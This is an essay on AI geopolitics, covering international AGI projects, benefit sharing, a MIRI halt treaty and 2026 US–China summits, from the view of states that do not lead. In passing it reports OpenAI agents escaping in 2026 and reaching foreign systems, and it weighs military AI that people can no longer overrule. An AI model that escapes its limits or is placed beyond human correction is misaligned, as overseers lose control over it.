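If a conflict would destroy half of what is at stake, no advantage from surprise can meet this condition. If it would destroy only 5 percent, an advantage (f) of just 3 percentage points is enough. A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a nuclear threat because the state making it would lose less by carrying it out, but that also makes striking first more tempting.

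Fearon doubts that the advantages of attacking first are often enough on their own to cause a war. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about these advantages, they did not conclude that one side would always want to attack. He thinks the advantages mainly make other disputes harder to settle, and the United States and China already have one over Taiwan.

A safer way for a rising state to reassure others is to give away some of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. Fearon interprets this custom, known as "compensation", as a way to prevent war. The leading AI state could similarly share its models or chips, perhaps through a joint project. Unlike a promise, chips in another country's data centre would be difficult to take back.

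### What would work before and after dominance

The devices differ most in what happens to them once the leading state no longer needs anyone's help.

| Device | While the leader needs others | Once it is dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and laws | Breaking them costs the leader allies | They hold only if its own voters and courts insist |
| Written assurances | Useful if both sides deliver in stages | The other side has nothing left to withhold |
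| Threats to disable data centres | A strong deterrent, but a risky one | They fail once the leader can protect or replace its machines |
| Nuclear retaliation | Deters invasion | May still deter invasion, but cannot secure access to AI |
| AI that refuses to attack | Delays and exposes an abuse | Binding only if people can no longer overrule it |

Only nuclear weapons and an AI that nobody can overrule have a good chance of restraining a dominant state against its will. Forethought advises middle powers to keep their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but among the American allies discussed here, only Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons. The others have to secure most of their protection before the leading state becomes dominant.

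Other states could start by asking the United States to publish the rules that its government's most powerful models follow. Forethought recommends publishing these rules and wants military AI to obey international law. If an AI has to obey both the US Constitution and the president, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask, how sure must it be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses? The rules would have to settle this. The same question arises for an order that might violate international law, since governments usually have lawyers who will defend a decision to use force.

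International law would protect other countries much better from invasion than from vassalage. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state's independence, but states are much freer to apply economic pressure. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. It did not consider the American trade embargo a breach of the customary rule against intervention. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. A military AI that followed the court's reading of the law might have refused to mine the harbours but could have helped to run the embargo.

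Publishing the rules would not prove that a secret military model followed them. The Pentagon might also resist any rule stricter than American law, given its demand in early 2026 to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. But allied governments could ask to run their own tests on the models. Britain's AI Security Institute has already helped test the safeguards on an American model, and it could check whether a military version refuses clearly illegal orders. The United States would probably not let foreign testers see its most secret systems. If it refused even limited tests, its allies would at least learn of the refusal while they still had chips and machines to bargain with.

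## Would shared ownership, votes or benefits reduce the fear?

Sharing ownership, votes or benefits could reduce the fear considerably for a close American ally, somewhat for a poor country, and probably very little for China. Allies could block important decisions if enough of them acted together. A poor country would mostly get money and access without a say. China would have to give up its own frontier models to join a project that the United States controlled.

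Researchers have worked out three main designs. Several governments could own an AGI project together, a company could sell shares to people everywhere, or the leading state could keep control and promise benefits to other states.

### MacAskill's project owned by several governments

In January 2026 William MacAskill published a plan for a group of mostly democratic governments to jointly build AGI and then superintelligence. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise.

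The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out makes it easier for China to join. Other countries could become members by buying shares and accepting the project's rules.

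| Shareholder | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later members, companies and individuals, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Apparently none for non-members |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, including choosing the rules the AI follows, deploying a model and releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. To reach two-thirds, the United States would need almost 15 percentage points from other shareholders, and any four founders could still block a major decision.

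This protection would be weaker if the treaty counted only shares that carry votes. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 percent, and neither they nor non-members had votes. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 67 votes, or 78 percent, and its allies could rely only on the rule about six founders.

The allies also could not make the United States do anything, even if every other shareholder voted together. They could only block some of its decisions, such as deploying a dangerous model. Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto enforcement against itself. Withdrawing a model is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States might be able to repeat the June 2026 shutdown by a simple majority. An ally negotiating this treaty should try to change both provisions.

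Members would agree to get the project's permission before training models above a set size outside it. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies could otherwise afford. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it could slow down at a dangerous moment without a competitor overtaking it.

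The most serious practical objection is that the United States could seize the project once it had AGI, since half of the computing power would be on American soil. To guard against this, MacAskill proposes that the nine founders each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and that six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Each founder would also have access to switches that disable the data centres.

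Encryption protects a stored model better than one in use. A model's weights must be readable while it runs, so a government that controlled the building might be able to copy the weights unless the chips kept them secret. MacAskill also concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If the founders' shares of the chips matched their shares of the project, the eight allies together could destroy only 15 percent of the chips.

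MacAskill tentatively favours the plan but has become less sure of it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that companies would solve the problem of controlling AI for ordinary commercial reasons. In that case, a monopoly would bring less benefit but would still concentrate power.

### How the United States lost control of Intelsat

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the US chose to share a technology it could have developed alone. The US wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the space race and gain influence in developing countries. A network imposed by one country would have won it less goodwill.

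In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements. Voting power depended on each country's expected use of the network. The United States started with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent, however many countries joined. COMSAT, an American company created for the purpose, managed the network.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days, an extra 8.5 points were enough to settle some matters, including budgets and contracts, so the Europeans could not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

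The United States got these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent. COMSAT lost management of the system after a transition that ended in 1979. Every member country got one vote in a new assembly, but votes in other bodies still depended on how much each member used the system.

Intelsat shows that a leading state will sometimes agree to give up part of its control and then keep to the agreement. But everyone involved expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The United States cared most about early choices, such as what type of satellite to build, and accepted less influence later.

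Allies in an AGI project might instead have the least to offer when they renegotiate. MacAskill's interim treaty would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. In the earlier growth example, a leader whose economy doubles every year has 90 percent of world output after five years. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects its dominance to grow. Allies would be safer with a treaty that cut the American vote automatically on a fixed date, though they would still need a way to enforce it.

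Developing countries had no part in the first Intelsat negotiations, because the United States expected them to demand one vote per country. They still benefited later, because Intelsat could not charge different prices in different countries. When competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. Rich countries eventually stopped supporting this arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

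### Bostrom's company with foreign shareholders

Governments could share ownership of AGI without a new treaty by letting foreigners buy shares in the companies that already build AI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines an American "AGI Corp" that sells shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world. Each foreign country's government and citizens, including those of rival countries, could together own perhaps up to 20 percent. The model also works with several competing companies, which is closer to the current situation.

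Some shares would carry more influence than others. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, but classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Suppose 1 percent of the shares were class C and the rest class A. The owners of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes, so foreigners could own most of the company with only 9 percent of the votes. A 20 percent limit would mean little unless it applied to votes as well as shares.

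Although shareholders are mostly rich, Bostrom argues that ownership of the world's shares is less unequal than ownership of an AGI project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership. For the American project it would be about 0.96, because 95.8 percent of humanity would own none of it.

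This is a good argument against an all-American project, but it does not make the company fair. A farmer in Bangladesh with no savings would own nothing in either case. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people who cannot afford them. But a 0.1 percent stake in a company worth $10 trillion would cost $10 billion, and the countries whose people most need the income could least afford it.

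The host government could also take over the company. Bostrom thinks an AGI company might be more vulnerable to this than an arms manufacturer, because it could make enormous profits and matter greatly to national security while employing few people. He suggests putting some data centres abroad and writing protections for investors into law and treaties. Several countries could hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would stop unless enough of those countries kept sending approval.

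Bostrom relies most on shareholders to protect the company from seizure. If powerful people in the United States and elsewhere own part of it, they have a reason to oppose its seizure. The shareholders' wealth therefore helps protect the company, though it also makes the company unequal. Wealthy investors may have other interests, however. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic in June 2026, and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that preceded the shutdown.

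Even without a seizure, the American government could decide what the company sells and to whom. A German who owned Anthropic shares in June would still have lost access to Fable 5. The host country would also collect most of the tax on the company's profits, which Bostrom gives as a reason for other countries to prefer a project like Intelsat. The main advantage of Bostrom's own model is that it needs little new law, so governments could start on it even if AGI were only a few years away.

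### Sharing benefits without votes

A leading state gives up least by sharing the benefits of a technology while keeping control of it. President Eisenhower proposed such a bargain to the United Nations in December 1953. Under Atoms for Peace, countries would accept inspections and limits on weapons work in return for peaceful nuclear technology and expertise.

*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* credits Eisenhower's initiative with helping to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, but finds that it also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*, Eisenhower was acting not only out of generosity but also to draw public attention away from the military uses of the atom and to shape the new world order.

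Copying the bargain for AI would be difficult because AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. A model that helps a Kenyan bank find flaws in its software can also help a criminal find them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that comparing AI to nuclear weapons also makes people expect too much of international efforts to stop models from spreading.

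*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what a leading state could share into access to models, the resources for building them, and the money made from them. Sharing each would create different risks for the recipient and the rest of the world.

Access to models is the easiest benefit both to provide and to withdraw. In early 2025, a software developer's moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, or 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices have fallen quickly since, but lower prices do not help the two billion people without an internet connection. Dennis and colleagues warn that if the leading state withdraws a benefit that a country has planned around, that country can end up more vulnerable than if it had never received it.

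Computing power gives a country more independence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, funded partly by development banks and donors. Open standards would let users move their work elsewhere. The United States could not switch off a centre in Nairobi as easily as it can block a model that runs in Texas.

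But chips that can adapt a model for Kenyan farmers might also help somebody build a dangerous one. Suppliers could monitor how the chips are used, or build limits into the hardware. Dennis and colleagues point out that such controls would reduce the independence the chips were supposed to provide.

Sharing money does not directly spread dangerous capabilities, and recipients can spend it on whatever they need. A public body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends, or governments could tax the industry. *Position* (2026), a paper that supports taxes on the use of AI, notes that countries with chips and frontier developers can tax them while other countries are left behind. It proposes designing the taxes so that both groups benefit.

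The main difficulty is getting rich countries to pay. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries gave more than the United Nations' aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. Sharing a tax on AI profits with other countries would need support from voters in these same rich countries, many of whom might have just lost their own jobs to AI.

The moral case for sharing is still strong. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They compare two inventions. An English family of surgeons kept its obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died in births that the instrument might have made safer. Volvo let every car maker use its three-point seat belt for free, and the belt has saved hundreds of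 thousands of lives in the United States alone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to benefit from the technology as separate from any right to a say in how it is governed. A leading state could therefore give people all the benefits they are owed and still hold unchecked power over them.

### The losses each design addresses

| Design | Access | Income | Security | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
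| International project, for founders | Use of the models and the right to buy frontier chips | Profits in proportion to investment | A veto over major decisions if enough founders join in, and switches in the data centres | Joint power to block the United States, but not to outvote it |
| International project, for non-members in good standing | Models the project chooses to offer them | Part of a 10% share | A promise to respect their sovereignty | None |
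| Open Global Investment | No guarantee | Dividends, for those who can buy shares | Indirect, through investors who oppose a seizure | Votes that depend on wealth and share class |
| Benefit sharing | Strong while the promise lasts | Strong while the promise lasts | Little, and dependence could make it worse | None |

### Germany, Bangladesh and China

Germany would do best as a founder of MacAskill's project. It has no leading AI developer to give up, and it would gain a share of the profits and could join other founders in blocking major American decisions. Buying shares in American companies would bring it income but much less protection. France would be less satisfied. It would not be a founder, although it has nuclear weapons and a leading European developer, Mistral. Mistral would also need the project's permission for its largest training runs.

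The project would offer Bangladesh a modest income and a promise. It would reserve 10 percent of its profits for countries in good standing, with half split equally among them and half divided by population. If every country qualified, Bangladesh would receive about 0.13 percent of the profits. If profits reached $10 trillion a year, that would be about $13 billion, or $75 per person, while the American share would be worth about $15,000 per American. The gap is partly a return on investment, because the United States would have paid for its shares. An extra $75 per person would still matter to a poor family.

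Bangladesh could not control whether the payments continued. The project's members would decide which countries were in good standing, and could cut the others off from all AI-related trade. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar danger in benefit sharing, where a leading state restricts a technology that would otherwise spread, then offers to ease the restriction in return for concessions.

A poor country may also have too little that the leader wants. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) considers a future in which much of the global South is bypassed rather than exploited, because science, capital and political power have concentrated elsewhere. In that case, a guaranteed income or a computing centre would help people there more than a veto over how the United States uses its models.

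China is the hardest case. Under MacAskill's plan, it could join by buying some of the remaining 23 percent, but not as a founder. It would have to stop training frontier models independently, while the United States kept 52 percent of the project and half of its computing power. This resembles the Baruch Plan, under which the Soviet Union would have had to give up developing its own bomb before the United States gave up its weapons.

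If China refused, it would lose access to AI trade, and the project's members would try to keep chip suppliers from selling to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar agreement that would withhold the most advanced chips from states that stayed out. These penalties could slow China down, but they would also make losing the race worse for it, which in the race models gives a state more reason to take risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that clubs of advanced states can deepen divisions between countries, which is also a criticism of the nuclear regime.

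Bostrom's company would require less of China, which could buy shares and keep its own developers. In Tan's model of the last stage of a race, giving the loser 20 percent of AGI's value raises the threshold for deploying AGI by two-thirds compared with giving the loser nothing. A 20 percent shareholding would have that effect only if China trusted the United States to honour it and dividends could make up for a loss of power. Bostrom does not expect shares to make rivals abandon their projects at present, though he thinks they might reduce the urgency a little. Shares could matter more if both governments came to believe that racing was extremely dangerous.

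Sharing technology with China might have the opposite effect. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which a state that is behind joins a race it would otherwise have avoided, because the shared technology gives it a better chance of winning. Money and shares are therefore safer to offer a rival than chips or model weights.

### Who should have a vote?

The founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have about 770 million people, roughly 9 percent of humanity. He admits that this arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only way to get the United States to share control at all.

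In Forethought's paper on AGI and world government, he and Rose Hadshar argue that the exclusion matters less than it seems. They want decisions about the future to reflect many moral views. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people increases the number represented a hundred-million-fold. Moving from several hundred million to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold. Neither arrangement would represent future people, animals or digital minds, who may make up most of those affected.

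MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that giving everyone a vote could make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

One proposal would fix each country's voting power in advance. If votes were proportional to population, a country could gain power after AGI by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens. If each country had one vote, people in about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much influence as an American.

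A citizen of Bangladesh could reply that counting in factors of ten makes the first and second steps look equal, although the second adds nearly ten times as many people. It also matters who those people are, because nine governments with very different moral views might still agree to keep most of the profits for themselves. Disagreements within a coalition protect outsiders only if some member is willing to take their side.

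The argument for democracy does not explain the list of founders either. India is a democracy with more people than all nine founders combined, but it is not on the list. MacAskill chose the founders for their existing intelligence ties and their role in making chips. These are practical reasons, and they do not give Indians a moral reason to accept being left out.

MacAskill and Hadshar's best answer is that if other countries insist on a vote for everyone, the United States may build AGI alone. That could be worse, because a would-be dictator could capture one government more easily than nine. A Bangladeshi who would have no vote in either case still has good reason to prefer the coalition to American rule, but that doesn't mean they consent to it.

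Outsiders could have some say without running the project. After 1973, each country had one vote in Intelsat's assembly, while larger users kept more power elsewhere in the organization. A similar assembly for AGI could decide whether a country was in good standing, or whether a member had broken its promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. The United States would keep control over how the project built AI, but it could no longer cut Bangladesh off without persuading governments outside the coalition.

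## Would a treaty to hold back superintelligence protect states that do not lead?

A treaty that kept every country from building superintelligence would protect non-leading states from the worst kind of subordination, because no country would gain a decisive lead. It would not make them less dependent on the AI that American and Chinese companies have already built. If Washington and Beijing ran the treaty alone, it could also give them new power over other countries.

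A working limit on superintelligence prevents the leading state from reaching the point where it no longer needs other countries. Shares, votes and written assurances would have to remain effective even after that point. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with superintelligence could turn international relations from anarchy, where no state rules the others, into a hierarchy. A superintelligence that escaped human control might put itself at the top instead. A working limit protects Germany and Kenya from both outcomes. Other states would still have to make the leader comply, but they could do so while it was still vulnerable to sanctions.

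### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four MIRI researchers, contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

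The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The council could later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

The main limit applies to the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A rough calculation shows what that rule achieves. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would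 need

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years,

to complete a run at the upper limit. It would pass the lower one in a week.

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to monitored chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, so the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which is few enough for governments to check on them through interviews.

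A country such as Brazil would therefore have to disclose its chips, admit inspectors, restrict some of its scientists and help keep chips from states outside the treaty. In return, it could expect security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A state that stayed out would face export controls and possibly sanctions. If it began building superintelligence, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, and this wording does not rule out force.

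The two leading states could not hold back superintelligence alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between them without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. In a later post, MIRI argues that the treaty could work without every state if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to join or at least cooperate.

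The draft's focus on controlling training has dated quickly. It rests on the assumption that governments would act before anyone had built AI that could automate much of AI research. Scher and colleagues say that after that point a treaty would also have to control how people run existing models, which would require more invasive checks. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that developers are near that point, if they have not already reached it.

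### A pact that would not wait for the superpowers

In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, published by the NUS Asia Research Institute, Alex Capri argues that the two leading states have chosen rivalry, so middle powers must build the international safety framework. The researchers who described the Vassal's Wager have designed a binding pact for this purpose. It would use inspections like those in MIRI's draft, but its members would put pressure on the superpowers from outside.

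The pact would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's output and 20 percent of its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If a non-member's research crossed agreed red lines, every member would impose the same penalties at the same time, so that no single country faced all the retaliation. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

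The population requirement is harder for America's allies to meet than the economic one. The shares below are approximate and use market exchange rates.

| Possible members | World output | World population |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% |
| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% |
| EU and India only | 22% | 23% |

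Rich allies would need either India or several large developing countries to join them. This pact might suit India better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, because every member would accept the same ban and would demand that the United States and China accept it too.

Members would face losses from the first day. Germany's own treaty could cut a German hospital off from its American models, much as an American order cut it off from Fable 5 in June 2026. Washington could also offer Japan or Poland better terms for leaving. The pact's designers suggest heavy penalties for members that defect, but they admit the pact would hold only if governments believed superintelligence threatened their countries' survival. They also expect economic pressure to fail if a superpower thinks it is close to winning.

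The threat of force is the least convincing part. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Few treaty members could seriously threaten American or Chinese data centres, and any that tried would risk a war with a nuclear power.

The designers hope one superpower would eventually join to turn the pressure on the other. That seems unlikely while both think they can win. The pact has a better chance of working as a bargaining bloc. If the United States and China wanted a halt, countries with a third of the world's output could refuse to help enforce it until they had a say in the terms.

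### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and neither government announced a limit on its own AI development. After the May meeting in Beijing, China's foreign ministry said the two countries had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson called the countries "two leading AI powers".

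Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. The White House said they would create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. Both governments confirmed the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States did not ease its export controls, according to Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) in *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0*.

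The presidents' accounts differed more in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But they agreed on "minimum guardrails", BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported, although the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, later told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

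These small steps towards safety cooperation give other countries little protection. When OpenAI's agents escaped in the summer of 2026, they reached a German wiki and an Australian government portal. A warning sent over a channel between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily have reached the German or Australian government.

European leaders had asked for more. Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing AI on 16 September, and eight EU members backed a call at the UN General Assembly to control frontier models. The economist Alicia García Herrero concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) that the Washington summit had ignored European leaders and that the rest of the world was "not part of the conversation". President Putin also attended the Shenzhen meeting, which Gideon Rachman called "Yalta 2.0" in *The trouble with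 the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). At Yalta in 1945, American, British and Soviet leaders settled Poland's borders with no Polish government present.

Many developing countries have responded by working with one or both powers. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Kazakhstan takes investment from both sides, but Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) describes its position as "very precarious". Countries like Kazakhstan gain some influence while the powers compete for them, but could lose it if the powers started making decisions together.

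### Two governments in charge

Other countries should worry less about two rivals running a treaty than about one state with superintelligence. Each rival would watch the other for cheating, and a country that one of them mistreated could turn to the other. But no other country could overrule them when they agreed, and they would often share an interest in keeping everyone else behind. If Brazil wanted to train a model above the limit, for example, it would need permission from two governments whose companies had already trained many such models.

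The rules for ending the halt matter even more. Scher and colleagues would lift it only after researchers had spent years solving problems in controlling AI and experts agreed that their methods worked. They suggest that a project monitored by the whole world could then build superintelligence, and that leaders might first require progress on the problem of concentrated power, but they leave the details open. If the council still had only two members, the United States and China could decide to build superintelligence together, and every other state would face the original danger from two governments instead of one.

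The two powers might also secure each other's cooperation by making concessions that harm other countries. An online essay, *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, argues that if preventing a catastrophe depends on cooperation from China and Russia, the United States may have to stop annoying them over Taiwan, Tibet and Ukraine.

Taiwan has the most reason to worry. President Trump called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and in September a package worth more than $14 billion was still waiting for White House approval, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Other American officials said policy on Taiwan had not changed, and Jerdén and colleagues found no publicly confirmed concession at the Washington summit. Nothing public connects the delay to AI, but the episode shows that a president may treat a smaller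 partner's security as something to trade. A superintelligence treaty would be a much stronger reason to do so.

A halt could make Taiwan safer in another way. China would no longer have to fear that Taiwanese chips were about to give the United States permanent dominance, so it would have one less motive to attack the factories. But the United States might care less about defending the factories if it could no longer use their chips to train better models.

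### The frozen ranking

A halt would leave the United States ahead. Its companies would keep their best models and their lead in computing power, and everyone else would have to stay behind. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Under that limit, neither Mistral nor the allied project that Leicht proposed could legally train an equivalent model.

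Normally a country in this position could catch up through better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to train a model of a given ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a developer who stayed within the limit could match a model trained with R times as many calculations after

ln R / ln 3 years.

That is about 15 months for DeepSeek-R1, and a little over four years for a model trained with 100 times the permitted amount. But the treaty would ban most of the research behind this improvement, because the same research would let someone build superintelligence with fewer chips. The ban would therefore also preserve the ranking of states.

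China has the strongest reason to object. García Herrero argues that it is narrowing the gap in models and adding power stations much faster than the United States, so a ceiling now would stop it just as these advantages began to matter. When Amodei proposed pacing AI while tightening export controls, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. Scher and colleagues, however, warn that the treaty they propose "cedes the U.S. technological lead". Both concerns are fair. The United States would keep its current lead but lose the chance to turn it into dominance. That would protect China, which in return would have to give up its chance to overtake.

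Bangladesh would give up almost nothing under a treaty, because it was never going to train a frontier model. Germany would lose the option of building one with its allies. But the United States would still need South Korean memory and Dutch chipmaking machines, so its allies, including Germany, would keep bargaining power that they would lose in a race. For most countries, a fixed gap in AI capability is much better than one that widens every month, provided that they can use the leading states' models.

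### What weaker states could ask for in return

MIRI's draft treaty would not stop the United States from repeating its June 2026 order. Other countries should therefore ask for a right to use permitted models on the same terms as Americans. They could lose that right as suddenly as they lost access in June, so it would be safer to run copies of the models in several countries. The treaty would already put large groups of chips in monitored facilities. Some of those could be in Nairobi or Frankfurt, with inspectors making sure that nobody stole the models or trained new ones.

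States that do not lead could also ask for council seats. South Korea and the Netherlands could argue that they already have the "specific leverage" that Scher and colleagues mention, but Kenya could not. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency is one model for including both kinds of country. Of its 35 seats, 13 go to members with advanced nuclear technology, chosen partly by region, and 22 go to elected members.

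Giving more states a seat would slow decisions, which could be dangerous during a secret training run. The treaty could let a few members order an urgent inspection but require a large majority, including states that cannot build superintelligence, to raise the training limit or end the halt. Weaker states would then have the most say over the decisions that could subordinate them. The United States and China could still withdraw, but they would have to do it openly and against the votes of countries that supply their chips.

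Weaker states should also ask to send their own inspectors. Scher and colleagues emphasise checks that the United States and China make on each other, which would leave a state like Germany relying on what those two governments chose to reveal. German or Kenyan inspectors in American data centres could see whether a leader was preparing to break the treaty. These inspectors might also help the leaders, since China could find a Kenyan inspector easier to accept than an American one.
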